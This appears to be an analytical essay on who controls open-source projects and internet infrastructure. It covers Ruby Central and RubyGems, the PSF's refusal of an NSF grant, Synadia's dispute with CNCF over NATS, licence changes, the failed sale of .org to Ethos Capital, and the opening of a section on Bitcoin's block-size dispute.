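Ruby Central was still financially insecure after the lock-out. In April 2026 it announced that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted ways with its executive director, its chief financial officer and its public relations agency. Board members took over much of the work as volunteers. In *Ruby Central*, Masiero traces the trouble to the loss of Sidekiq's money the year before.

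Shopify's four-year gift ended in June. *Ruby Shield*, Ruby Central's review of the programme, concluded that such important infrastructure should not depend on "the generosity of a single company". Ruby Central now asks companies to pay jointly through the Ruby Alliance, which Shopify has joined. Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, describes this as Shopify's return after nine months away, which does not fit Ruby Central's statement that the earlier programme ran until June. The difference matters because, if Shopify left soon after the lock-out, the lock-out is unlikely to have been part of a deal to keep it as a sponsor.

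Ruby Central says its new bylaws limit how many directors may come from one company and include rules on conflicts of interest. Directors still choose their own successors. Arko points out that two of the five directors work for Gusto and Thoughtbot, both members of the Alliance, so sponsors' employees help decide how to spend sponsors' money. Under a plan in Ruby Central's *Governance*, sponsors and the wider community will each pick a representative to help shape major decisions, but the board keeps control. In late July, Ruby Central's *Community::SteeringCommittees* described the committees meant to bring in more outsiders as still "forming".

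RubyGems and Bundler have survived, and a new version came out in November (Shibata, 2026, *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1*). gem.coop offers developers their own space to publish in, but it also copies every package from RubyGems.org, so it still depends on the service it was meant to rival. Arko's dispute with Ruby Central was unresolved at the end of July. He says Ruby Central will drop its threat to sue him over the server access only if he gives up his claims to the name Bundler and to possible back pay.

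### What would have helped

No agreement settled who owned the repositories, so control went to whoever had the highest rights on GitHub. This let Shibata make Haught an owner without a vote. The maintainers' claim was also imperfect, because Schneeman found that someone had held top-level rights on Ruby Central's behalf until February 2025, when Arko removed them. The 2021 merger would have been a good time to write down who could appoint and remove owners, and to give the Bundler name to a neutral party.

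Emde proposed rules that would have required a vote to remove an owner for anything except inactivity. The board acted four days later, and Haught had called the rules "a great start" that same day. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) later acknowledged gaps in governance and access management.

More funders, or enough savings to cover a year's costs, would probably have helped most. A clear ownership rule might have stopped the board from taking the code, but its members would still have believed that refusing meant closing the organisation. The promise that Shopify's gift came without conditions was no protection because it covered only what Shopify could claim in return, and directors still worried about what would happen when the gift ran out.

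Moving the tools to the Ruby core team separates them from Ruby Central's budget, but it separates them less from Shopify, which employed many members of that team in 2022. A senior developer at Shopify was also one of the maintainers of RubyGems.org in September 2026, according to Tagwerker (2026), in *Rails World '26*.

### How the Python Software Foundation could say no

In October 2025, the month Ruby Central gave up the repositories, the Python Software Foundation (PSF) turned down a $1.5 million grant because of the conditions attached. The PSF supports the Python language and its package service, PyPI. The US National Science Foundation had recommended it for the grant to improve PyPI's security, partly by automatically screening every upload for signs of malware.

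The terms of the NSF grant required the Python Software Foundation (PSF) to declare that it would run no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion, even with money from other sources. The PSF said in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that supporting a "diverse and international community of Python programmers" was part of its written mission. Its board voted unanimously to withdraw, according to Particle.news' *Python Foundation Declines $1.5 Million NSF Grant Over Anti-DEI Contract Terms*.

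Harihareswara notes that the grant would have run for two years, and Willison (2025) puts the PSF's annual budget at just under $6 million. The PSF therefore gave up the equivalent of about an eighth of its budget each year. Sidekiq's money had been a little under a fifth of Ruby Central's budget. That difference seems too small to explain why the PSF's board felt free to refuse and Ruby Central's did not.

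It mattered more that the PSF had never had the money. By refusing, it gave up a project, whereas Ruby Central's directors thought they would lose the income that paid for a running service. Accepting was also risky, because the government could have reclaimed money already spent if it decided that the PSF had broken the terms. Repaying the whole grant would have taken at least a quarter of a year's budget. The PSF therefore had reasons of both caution and principle to refuse, which makes its refusal a weaker test of the mission alone.

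The wording of the PSF's mission probably helped too, because the condition contradicted a phrase in it almost directly and left the directors little to argue about. Ruby Central's promise to support the whole community was vaguer, and its directors could tell themselves that keeping RubyGems.org online served everyone. The PSF's members also elect its board, unlike Ruby Central's, though the unanimous vote doesn't show that elections made the difference. The PSF also didn't have to choose between its mission and keeping PyPI running.

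## Licence changes in open-source software and the dispute over NATS

Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers fought over who controlled the code, but the code stayed open source. A company with enough rights in a program can also relicense it, which means releasing later versions under different, usually more restrictive, terms. Users and outside contributors often see this as a broken promise, because many of them chose the software on the understanding that it would stay open.

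### How a company relicenses

Developers own the copyright in the code they write. An open-source licence lets other people use that code but does not make them its owners. A company that wants to change the terms of a whole program usually gathers the rights first:

1. It asks outside contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which lets it release their work on terms of its choosing.
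2. Its own employees write the rest, so it ends up with sufficient rights in the whole program.
3. It announces that the next version will come under a new licence.
4. Earlier versions keep their old terms. People who object can fork the last open version, but they have to find another name for it.

MongoDB changed the licence of its database in October 2018. The old licence, the AGPL, is "copyleft", meaning that anyone who passes on a changed version, or runs one as an online service, must share the changes on the same terms. The new licence, which MongoDB wrote itself, makes much heavier demands on companies that sell the database as a service. The AGPL does not let outsiders add restrictions, but MongoDB could make the switch because its contributors had signed contributor licence agreements (CLAs).

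In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and networks, to the Business Source License (BSL). Anyone can read BSL code, but using it in production (for real work) requires a paid licence or an exception. Dolan (2023) points out in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* that each company writes its own exceptions, so users have to study every BSL licence separately. The restrictions expire after a set period of up to four years. Several smaller companies that worked with Terraform soon launched a fork, OpenTofu. Governor doubted that it could break through without the backing of a large cloud company. It has at least lasted, and it had its own event at the 2026 European conference of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF).

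The company Redis announced more restrictive licence terms for its database, also called Redis, on 20 March 2024. By 28 March the Linux Foundation had launched a fork, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer who had spent four years on Redis's core team, led the effort.

Redis seems to have taken a shorter route to its licence change than MongoDB did. Dmitrenko (2026), in *Why Memory Components Fail*, attributes every licence change in a catalogue, including Redis's, to a CLA. But Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote in a comment quoted by Governor that he had chosen the BSD licence because he wanted to avoid collecting copyright from every contributor. BSD is a "permissive" licence, which lets anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms as long as they keep the original notices. Redis could therefore restrict its later versions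 without asking the contributors. The Apache licence, which NATS uses, gives everyone the same freedom.

Companies that relicense usually complain that cloud providers sell their software without paying for its development. The complaint is often fair, but relicensing may not solve the problem. Governor's colleague Rachel Stephens examined MongoDB, Elastic, Confluent and HashiCorp, and their firm sees no clear relationship between licence changes and growth in revenue or share price. On 1 May 2025 Redis made its software open source again by releasing Redis 8 under the AGPL, which has stricter terms than the old BSD licence. Competition from Valkey may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

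### Synadia tries to take NATS back

NATS passes messages between the parts of large computer systems. Its users include AT&T, Capital One and Walmart, according to The Stack's *We want it back*. Derek Collison created NATS about fifteen years ago and runs Synadia, the venture-backed company that does most of the work on it. In 2018 Synadia gave the project to CNCF, which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

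Under its charter, CNCF requires every project it accepts to transfer its name and logo to the Linux Foundation. Code must be released under the Apache licence unless the board approves an exception. The rule on names matters because the Apache licence would not stop Synadia from selling a restricted version of NATS. Users identify the original version by its name, so a company that owns the name can restrict the software and keep most of the users. Companies that respect the rule fork under a new name, as Grafana did in 2022 when it turned CNCF's Cortex into Mimir.

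Both sides agree that Synadia had not transferred the NATS name before the dispute began, but they disagree about why. In November 2024 the Linux Foundation (2024) listed NATS among names it was using or had applied to register, not among its registered trademarks.

According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Collison promised in writing in 2018 to hand over the name and logo. Major League Baseball then objected to the name because the Washington Nationals are often called the Nats. CNCF says it paid for lawyers and rejected settlement terms that would have limited the community's use of the name. It gave Synadia a choice between renaming the open project and transferring the trademarks once the dispute was over. Synadia chose the transfer and later accepted $10,000 from CNCF towards its legal costs, but it kept the trademarks.

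Collison gave his side on the podcast The Changelog. He said CNCF had been unwilling to fight and had offered him a conference keynote if he changed the name. So Synadia, then a year old, fought the case with its own money and won. The registration that Docket Alarm lists covers software "not relating to sports". Collison had believed he owed the transfer only when NATS "graduated" to CNCF's highest level. NATS tried to graduate in 2020 and failed because too much of its server code came from Synadia. He conceded that the rules had changed by the time NATS joined and that critics were right that he should have known better.

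CNCF left the matter unresolved for about five years. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, told Runtime that the foundation had assumed its members would follow the rules they had signed (*How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*).

On 27 March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded that CNCF hand over the nats.io domain and the project's GitHub account within two weeks. They called the charter's trademark clause "not an actual assignment of any rights" and too vague to enforce. Synadia planned, in a written exit proposal, to take exclusive control of the project and put the NATS server under the BSL. CNCF refused and made the dispute public in late April. According to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*, the Linux Foundation had decided on 23 April to ask the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations.

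In *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, Collison (2025) replied that Synadia had never considered "blanket relicensing" and that an Apache version of the server would always remain available. This was true but incomplete. He later explained on the podcast that Synadia would have put all its effort into the BSL version, with new work reaching the Apache version after two years, so users who wanted open-source software would always have been two years behind. Collison also objected that people had confused the licence question with the plan to leave CNCF, but the exit proposal had linked the two by stating that Synadia would adopt the BSL "upon leaving CNCF".

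Collison's complaint about money was more persuasive. He wrote that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of the contributions to the server. CNCF answered that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS, but both figures can be right if most of those contributions were small. He put the cost of development at more than $30 million over about a decade, while large companies used the software without paying. CNCF had spent over $90,000 on two security audits and given legal and marketing help, which was useful but small by comparison. Still, Synadia had accepted CNCF's conditions in return for that support, and it was always free to fork the code under another name.

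Synadia backed down within a week of the dispute becoming public. On 1 May, CNCF (2025) and Synadia announced a settlement in which Synadia agreed to assign its two trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF kept the domain and the code repositories, and NATS stayed under the Apache licence. Synadia may still sell a proprietary fork, but not under the name NATS. Two weeks later, in *Synadia and the NATS project*, Collison (2025) wrote that Synadia "had been considering" the BSL version and that the company would concentrate on paid products that work with the open server. The trademark office has since closed the cancellation case. In 2026 NATS was still a CNCF project, with Synadia as its main developer, and Synadia's *NATS Monthly* (2026) announced a new version in May.

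### What stopped Synadia

CNCF's charter obliges a company that donates a project to transfer the trademark too. Synadia hadn't transferred the NATS trademark, so CNCF defended NATS without that safeguard. Dmitrenko nonetheless treats NATS as proof that trademark transfer works, and mistakenly writes that the charter itself transfers the trademark when a project is donated.

CNCF controlled the NATS domain and GitHub account, so Synadia could not change either without CNCF's cooperation or a court order. In the Ruby Central dispute, the side with the highest GitHub permissions also won, but there no written rule supported its claim to the code. CNCF could also afford lawyers and had strong reasons to resist. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software company Chainguard, said the fight was about "protecting the integrity of the CNCF itself", because its promise to users would mean little if companies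 could take projects back.

Public criticism seems to have mattered at least as much. Collison told Runtime that the damage and "the ugliness" were not worth it, and he later credited feedback from customers and partners for the change of plan. The parties settled before anyone ruled on whether Synadia's promise was binding. The open licence survived the dispute, but the case is weaker evidence for the charter clause, which might have failed against a company that cared less about its reputation.

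CNCF seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to its *Minutes of a meeting of the Governing Board* (2025), by June it was checking whether all its projects had assigned their trademarks, and it expected the check to take at least several months. The December minutes mention no result.

Another weakness of the charter is that two-thirds of CNCF's board can amend it, provided the change fits the Linux Foundation's purpose. CNCF's *Minutes of a meeting of the Governing Board* (2026) show that 14 of the 18 board members at the December meeting represented companies, including Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies compete with one another, so they are unlikely to agree to a licence that favours one of them, but they would be less reliable in defending a rule that all of them found inconvenient.

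### How often it happens

The catalogue by Dmitrenko, an independent researcher, is the best available attempt to find out whether foundations make such changes rarer. It lists 105 projects that store and process data or support AI systems, and covers January 2018 to May 2026. Most of the projects came from a popularity ranking of databases, CNCF's project list and a guide by practitioners, and Dmitrenko added six by hand. A project had an "adverse event" if, for example, its owner moved it to a licence that was not open source, took features out of the open edition to sell them, or abandoned the open edition.

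| Type of project | Projects | With an adverse event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company in control, venture-backed | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Foundation, funded without venture capital | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Foundation, with one venture-backed company doing the work | 3 | 1 | too few to say |
| All others | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Dmitrenko's main result compares the first two rows. Adverse events were about 18.4 times as common in the first group (46%) as in the second (2.5%). But the 2.5% comes from a single event, the acquisition and retirement of products around the data companies Hortonworks and Cloudera in 2019. With one more event, the second group's rate would be 2 in 40, or 5%, and the ratio would halve to 9.2. Combining all 43 foundation projects has nearly the same effect, giving a rate of 2 in 43, or 4.7%, and a ratio of 9.9.

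The comparison is more reliable if it counts only licence changes. Fifteen of the 62 projects outside foundations moved to a licence that was not open source, while none of the 43 foundation projects did. At the same rate, about ten of the foundation projects would have changed. But part of this difference follows from the definitions, because Dmitrenko classes a project as "single-vendor" only if one company can relicense it alone.

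The sample is not random, and Dmitrenko does not report that anyone else checked the classifications. Three of the six projects added by hand had adverse events, which is partly why Dmitrenko chose two of them, Mem0 and Zep. Both probably belong in the first group, in which case removing them lowers its rate only to 44%. The catalogue also contains mistakes. Dmitrenko records no adverse event for the database Couchbase, but Dolan lists it as moving from the Apache licence to the BSL in March 2021. NATS belongs in the third row, not the second, since Synadia has venture investors. Neither error changes the ratio much.

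Even a perfect catalogue would show only a correlation. Founders who expect to restrict their software later have good reason not to give it to a foundation, and investors may prefer projects that a company can restrict. Foundations probably prevent some licence changes, since one did so in the NATS case, but we can't work out how many from the ratio.

### Linkerd: open code, paid releases

Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of an application, shows what a foundation's rules do not cover. Like NATS, it is a CNCF project under the Apache licence and depends on one venture-backed company, in this case Buoyant. Unlike the NATS trademark during the dispute, the Linkerd trademark belonged to the foundation, and the Linux Foundation lists it among its registered trademarks.

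In February 2024 Buoyant announced that the open-source Linkerd project would stop publishing stable releases, the tested versions that most organisations run. Anyone who wanted one would have to get Buoyant's commercial edition. The code stayed open, so Buoyant broke no licensing rule and did not need to take the Linkerd name. CNCF said it would have to reassess Linkerd's status as a graduated project, according to Governor. Removing that status would have embarrassed Buoyant but would not have restored the stable releases.

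Anyone could in principle have built and tested stable versions from the open code, but this takes people who know the code well, and Buoyant employed all the core maintainers. Collison said on The Changelog that one talented engineer had needed most of a year, with tutoring, to work confidently in every part of the NATS server. If Synadia had left after losing the dispute, CNCF would have kept the name and the code but might have struggled to find maintainers.

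Dmitrenko calls this steward concentration, the degree to which one company employs the people who maintain a project. One possible measure is the share of the past year's code changes made by one company's employees. CNCF gives it some weight, since it kept NATS from graduating in 2020. But Linkerd graduated in 2021, so the test does not reliably guard against a project relying on one employer.

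Dmitrenko suggests that when a foundation blocks relicensing, companies whose investors demand revenue look for it in other ways, such as charging for releases. This is plausible, but it rests on one event in a handful of projects. Synadia was under similar pressure and, after the settlement, chose to sell extra products and keep adding new features to the open server.

Buoyant defended itself by saying that it earned nothing from many of the organisations that relied on Linkerd. Alexis Richardson, who had run Weaveworks, the failed company behind Flux, sided with Buoyant. He warned that CNCF had to make its projects worthwhile for the companies behind them or it would become the home of "poorly staffed second tier projects". His warning is reasonable, because even a charter that forbids a company to take a project's name cannot make the company pay maintainers.

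### PostgreSQL: no single owner

The database PostgreSQL has kept its licence since the 1990s. Thousands of people own parts of the copyright and have not signed it over to anyone, including the group that coordinates the project. Nobody could change the terms of the existing code without finding all of them and getting their consent. Dolan makes the same argument about Linux, the operating system core that the Linux Foundation is named after.

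Dmitrenko attributes PostgreSQL's stability to this dispersed copyright, but the explanation seems incomplete. Dispersed copyright strongly protects Linux because Linux has a copyleft licence, under which a company cannot add restrictions without the other owners' consent. PostgreSQL's licence is permissive, so any company may already sell a restricted version. According to Sanfilippo, Redis also had a permissive licence and its contributors had kept their copyright, but its licence still changed in 2024. Unlike PostgreSQL, Redis was controlled by one company, which also controlled the name and could present the restricted version as the next Redis.

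No company has that position in PostgreSQL. EnterpriseDB and several other firms employ its developers, and many more sell services built on it. If one of them launched a restricted version, the others would have the staff and the motive to continue the open one under the name that users already know.

A foundation can provide some of the same protection for a project that one company dominates. The creators of Apache Kafka, a system for moving streams of data, founded Confluent to build a business on it, but Kafka belongs to the Apache Software Foundation. When Confluent adopted a restrictive licence in 2018, it could apply the licence only to related tools that it owned.

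A young project can copy part of this by not using CLAs and by transferring its name before money is at stake. Getting several companies to employ its maintainers is much harder, and NATS still depended mainly on Synadia eight years after it joined CNCF.

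## The .org registry: a nonprofit tries to sell what it was trusted with

In the NATS dispute a company tried to take a project back from a foundation, but with .org the nonprofit itself was the seller. The Internet Society had won the right to run .org, the address ending that many charities use, by promising to look after noncommercial users. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the operation to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. Its board unanimously supported the sale, so only outsiders could stop it.

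### What the Society promised in 2002

A registry keeps the master list of names with one ending, such as .org, and runs the servers that other computers use to find them. Customers buy names from retailers called registrars, which pay the registry an annual wholesale fee for each name. A charity can switch to a cheaper registrar, but .org has only one registry, and leaving .org means giving up an address that donors may have known for twenty years. A registry can therefore raise its fee a long way before many customers leave.

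ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that oversees the domain name system, decides who runs each registry. In 2002 its .org contract with VeriSign, which also ran .com, was about to end, so it invited bids. The criteria in ICANN's *Reassignment of .org Top-Level Domain* (2002) required bidders to distinguish .org from endings meant for business, respond to the needs of noncommercial users and keep the wholesale fee "as low as feasible" while providing good service.

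The Internet Society is the organisational home of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It proposed to create a nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry (PIR), and appoint its board. *Responsiveness To The Non-Commercial Internet User Community*, part of the Internet Society's bid, promised noncommercial groups a "true home" and an advisory council drawn from their leaders. In a later letter to ICANN's board, the Internet Society (2002) wrote that PIR's nonprofit status "will ensure the registry remains sensitive to non-commercial concerns". The Internet Society also promised to keep the wholesale fee at $6.

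These promises helped it win. Of the eleven bidders, NeuStar had the best technical score and Unity did best on service to noncommercial users. But only the Society reached the top tier in both assessments, according to ICANN's *Final Staff Evaluation Report on the Proposals for Reassignment* (2002).

ICANN's staff also assured critics that no money would flow between PIR and the Society. They wrote that surpluses from .org "would not be used to subsidize ISOC" (the Society) and that the contract would say so. The Society had originally stated the opposite on its own website, according to InternetNews' *ISOC Defends .Org Nod*. The money did flow, and the Society came to depend on it long before trying to sell .org. In 2018 PIR gave the Society more than $48 million, about half of its revenue.

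### The sale to Ethos

The buyer, Ethos Capital, was a new firm that Erik Brooks had founded in 2019 after two decades at another private equity company. ICANN's former chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, took part in the purchase. Murphy (2023) reports in *Group to seek .io TLD takeover after OECD human rights ruling* that Ethos has since bought Identity Digital, a for-profit company that runs .info and many other registries.

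Under the plan, PIR would become a for-profit company wholly owned by Ethos. A $360 million loan would help pay for the purchase, and PIR would have to repay it, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020). In effect, .org users' fees would cover part of the cost of buying the registry.

The Society had a respectable reason to sell. Its board wrote in *The sale of PIR* that the Society would no longer rely on "one single revenue stream, from one company, in one industry". An endowment invested in many industries would have removed the risk of people losing interest in domain names. Mozilla had a similar dependence on Google.

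In *ISOC and the sale of .ORG*, Huizer objected that PIR already gave the Society a fairly stable income of about $45 million a year. The number of .org names was shrinking by about 3% a year, but he thought a moderate price rise could make up for that. An endowment of $1.135 billion would have had to earn about 4% a year to pay the Society the same amount, so the sale offered it more safety but not clearly more income.

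Ethos would have needed more money from .org than the Society did. If its investors and lenders together wanted 8% a year on the purchase price, that would be about $91 million a year. PIR had been passing $48 million a year to the Society. Spread over 10.5 million names, the difference would add about $4 a name to the wholesale fee of $9.93. Ethos could have tried to cover that by cutting costs or selling new services, but raising prices would have been the simplest way.

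ICANN had recently removed the main obstacle to higher prices. Until mid-2019, PIR's contract limited increases to 10% a year. ICANN lifted the cap when it renewed the contract, although more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and only six people supported it. PIR, which had not raised its fee for three years, told users not to worry. PIR's *An Open Letter to the .ORG Community* asked them to "remember, we are a nonprofit". The Society announced the sale less than five months after ICANN lifted the cap. Namecheap, a large registrar that challenged ICANN over both the cap and the sale, asked whether ICANN had known a sale was coming when it lifted the cap, but nobody has published evidence that it had.

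The Society negotiated in private and held no open auction. Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, argued that secrecy was the only way to get a deal done but that it had probably cost the Society money. An auction would have brought in other bidders and given .org's users time to object before the Society committed itself. Ethos did not publicly name its investors even after the announcement.

### The Society's board and the buyer's promises

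The Society had no internal safeguard that would have stopped the sale. The ban on distributing profits did not apply, because the money would have gone to another nonprofit. PIR's advisory council could not block a sale. The Society's trustees had to judge what was good for .org while their own organisation stood to receive a billion dollars.

One of them, Mike Godwin, wrote on CircleID that the endowment alone would not have won his vote and that he thought the sale was the best way to make .org thrive. This is the right kind of argument because it appeals to the original purpose rather than the budget. But it needed an example of something useful that PIR could do under Ethos but not as a nonprofit. ICANN and California's attorney general both looked for one and found no evidence of one.

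Ethos tried to reassure users with what it called Public Interest Commitments, which would become part of PIR's contract with ICANN. It first offered them in February 2020, three months after the sale became public, and PIR revised them twice. The April version contained five promises:

- PIR would limit price increases until June 2027.
- A Stewardship Council could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and on the use of customers' data.
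- A fund of unspecified size would support projects that benefited .org users.
- PIR would publish a yearly report assessing its own compliance.
- Any later change to the commitments would go through ICANN's public comment process.

The price promise was weaker than it looked. It allowed increases of 10% a year, the same as the cap ICANN had just lifted, so the fee could have roughly doubled by 2027. Ethos also said it expected to keep PIR for ten years, so after the promise expired it would have had about three years to charge what it liked before selling.

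ICANN's board had two objections to the Stewardship Council. First, the council might serve the owners it was meant to restrain, because Ethos would control PIR's board, which would have to approve the council's members. Second, PIR's duty to the community was built into its structure as a nonprofit, but under Ethos, ICANN would have to enforce that duty through a contract. ICANN did not want to become the "new backstop" so that Ethos could have the corporate form it preferred.

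One ICANN director, Avri Doria, disagreed. She argued that users would be better off with Ethos's promises, which could have been stronger, than with a PIR that stayed under the Society and guaranteed nothing about data or free expression. She was right that the alternative had no contractual guarantees, since the price cap was gone. But her argument assumes that a written promise from an owner with a reason to evade it protects users better than the habits of an owner with less reason to harm them.

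### ICANN's right to refuse

PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. This gave an outside body a veto. ICANN first said it had no authority to stop the sale, but changed its position as public pressure grew, according to The Register's *Internet Society gets tetchy over .org sale delay, half-threatens ICANN*. PIR maintained that ICANN could consider only the security, reliability and stability of the service. ICANN eventually decided it could weigh all the circumstances, including the public interest.

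On 30 April 2020 its board refused consent. The resolution gives these main reasons:

- PIR would stop being a nonprofit with a public mission and would owe duties to investors instead.
- The loan would benefit the Society, Ethos and the other investors but not .org, and PIR's forecasts of its ability to repay were speculative, especially in the uncertain economy of that spring.
- Nothing bound Ethos to its ten-year plan or stopped it from taking cash out of PIR.
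- Ethos had no record of running a registry, and PIR would not give the investors' exact stakes.
- The .org community had played little part in designing the deal, and many of its members opposed it.

The board that had to approve the sale said the Society's endowment, the main argument for selling, was outside the scope of its decision.

Ethos replied in a statement that ICANN had "overstepped its purview" and given in to outside pressure (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The Society said ICANN had acted as "a regulatory body it was never meant to be". Its chief executive added that the decision had taken far too long (Sullivan, 2020, *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*).

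Their complaint has some merit, because a company that signs a contract should be able to predict what the other party may object to, and ICANN had taken months to explain its own powers. But ICANN had chosen the Society in 2002 partly because PIR would be a nonprofit that answered to noncommercial users, so it is hard to see why ICANN should have had to ignore the loss of those qualities. No court or review panel settled the point. PIR did not ask ICANN to reconsider, and a panel declined to examine the matter in Namecheap's case because the sale had already failed.

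ICANN seems not to have been simply hostile to private equity, since it later let Ethos buy Donuts (now Identity Digital) from another private equity firm, in March 2021. Donuts had always been a business, so the sale broke no promise to noncommercial users. It also drew much less protest, which may have made approval easier.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and they later had a part in OpenAI's restructuring. In the .org case, the attorney general who mattered most was California's Xavier Becerra, who supervised ICANN but had no obvious authority over the seller. PIR was a Pennsylvania nonprofit headquartered in Virginia.

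California law requires the attorney general to hold charities to their articles of incorporation, and ICANN's articles commit it to the public interest in the "operational stability of the Internet". *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020) connects the private sale to these legal duties. After the sale, PIR would have to service a loan due in five years, pay taxes for the first time and satisfy investors. If its income fell short, it might have to cut its operations, which might make .org unreliable for users such as the Red Cross and the World Health Organization. Becerra concluded that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and said his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits.

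ICANN's contract allowed it to refuse, and Becerra came close to saying in his letter that it had to. Refusal also became the safer choice for ICANN's directors, because PIR might sue them if they blocked the sale, but their own supervisor might act against them if they allowed it. Some people in the industry worried that this set a precedent for campaigners to lobby one state official to overrule an international body.

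Pennsylvania had a more direct say but never used it. PIR needed approval from the state's Orphans' Court to become a for-profit company, and Attorney General Josh Shapiro could review the request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The internet’s governing body blocked the sale of the Pa.-based registry*. The process was unfinished at ICANN's deadline. ICANN counted the missing approval against the sale and said PIR could apply again if the court approved.

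### How close the sale came to going through

Without the protests, ICANN would probably have consented. Its first deadline was 19 January 2020, and it had previously treated such requests as fairly routine checks of money and technical competence. Becerra might not have intervened either, since his letter relied on the opposition of others, including 824 nonprofits that had signed a joint letter.

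It is harder to say what ICANN would have decided if the protests had happened but Becerra had not intervened. ICANN had begun asking PIR difficult questions in December, before he became involved, and its board wrote that his letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". Most of the board's other reasons would have applied without him.

The timing suggests that ICANN had not already decided to refuse the sale when Becerra's letter arrived on 15 April. Earlier that month it was still discussing how to improve the wording of Ethos's commitments. The day after the letter arrived, ICANN and PIR agreed on a final extension, and around the same time the sale was dropped from the agenda of a board meeting at the last minute. Murphy, who follows the industry closely, thinks the board made its decision at an unminuted session later that month. He gives most of the credit for the refusal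 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned against the sale, acting through the attorney general.

The records are too thin for confidence, but they suggest that ICANN would have approved the sale in return for firmer commitments if Becerra had stayed silent. The sale would still have needed Pennsylvania's approval, and nothing public shows whether Ethos would have received it. The pandemic also helped the opponents, because it made a large loan look riskier than it had in November.

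The sale was a real test of the veto, which held against a buyer with more than a billion dollars to spend. The veto worked because ICANN had nothing to gain from the sale and somebody with power over ICANN was watching. ICANN is not completely independent, however, since people move between it and the companies it oversees. Chehadé had gone from running ICANN to helping Ethos. *Burr joins PIR after leaving ICANN board* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Becky Burr, who was on ICANN's board in 2020, has since become an adviser to PIR.

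### Ownership and prices since 2020

The Society and Ethos ended their agreement, and PIR announced in Nevett's *Continued Stability for .ORG* that it was no longer for sale. It still belongs to the Society. According to PIR's *Annual Impact Report 2025*, it gave the Society and its foundation $61 million that year, and almost 60% of its revenue from each registration goes to the Society's work. The $1.135 billion endowment would have had to pay out about 5.4% to match the $61 million. The decline the Society wanted to insure against has not happened so far. In 2024, .org passed 11 million names while most other older domain endings were shrinking.

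PIR raised its wholesale fee from $9.93 to $11.00 on 1 June 2026, its first increase since 2016. Domain Name Wire's *org prices to increase on June 1* (2026) calculates that 10% annual increases under Ethos would have brought the fee to nearly $20. The price of .info makes that plausible. ICANN lifted the .info cap at the same time as .org's, and .info's for-profit owners, which have included Ethos since 2021, raised the fee from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025. Fees for .com and .net, which are still capped, have stayed closer to .org's. The .com fee rose to $10.97 in November 2026 (Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*), and .net will cost $12.00 from March 2027 (Murphy (2026), in *net prices going up*).

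ICANN has not restored the price cap on .org. An independent panel found in 2022 that ICANN had broken its own bylaws when it removed the caps, but the panel could only recommend that ICANN reconsider. ICANN commissioned an economist's report and decided against restoring them, and in 2025 a California court refused to make it negotiate. The June 2026 price increase was 10.8%, slightly more than the old cap would apparently have allowed in one year. PIR says it currently has no plans for further increases. It made a similar statement in 2019, and the Internet Society still has a use for the money.

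## Bitcoin: the dispute over block size

ICANN could stop the .org sale because the registry's contract required its consent. Bitcoin has no owner and no such contract. An unknown programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched the payment network in 2009, and anyone may run its software. In May 2017 a group of companies that claimed more than four-fifths of the network's mining power agreed to change one of its basic rules, but they gave up less than six months later.

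### Blocks, miners and nodes

Bitcoin's ledger grows by one block, a batch of payments, about every ten minutes. Miners run machines that compete to produce the next block, and the winner collects new bitcoins plus the fees users attach to their payments. Most miners join pools, whose operators usually choose what goes into the blocks. A full node is a computer that checks every block against the rules and ignores any block that breaks one, however much computing power went into producing it.

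In 2015, miners adopted a stricter rule on digital signatures, but about half of the mining power kept extending the chain without fully checking it, according to *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (Notland, Nowostawski and Li, 2023). Upgraded nodes rejected the invalid blocks, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income.

Developers call a change to these rules a fork, even if the network stays together. A soft fork makes the rules stricter. Nodes that have not upgraded still accept the new blocks, so a majority of miners can introduce it without a split. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbade, so old nodes reject the new blocks, and the network can split into two chains with separate coins. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, a soft fork often needs the support of 95% of miners, while a hard fork needs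 the entire "Bitcoin economy" to adopt it.

In 2015 a block could hold at most 1 MB, and directly raising that limit required a hard fork. The table compares three limits, assuming full blocks, one block every ten minutes and 400 bytes per payment.

| Block limit | Growth of the ledger per year | Payments per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 53 GB | 4 |
| 2 MB | 105 GB | 8 |
| 8 MB | 420 GB | 33 |

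With 8 MB blocks, Bitcoin could carry eight times as many payments, but every node would have to download and check eight times as much data. A new node would also have to download and check all the earlier blocks. Companies could easily handle the extra load, but some people running nodes at home would give up and have to trust somebody else to tell them whether miners were following the rules.

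### Cheap cash or money that nobody controls

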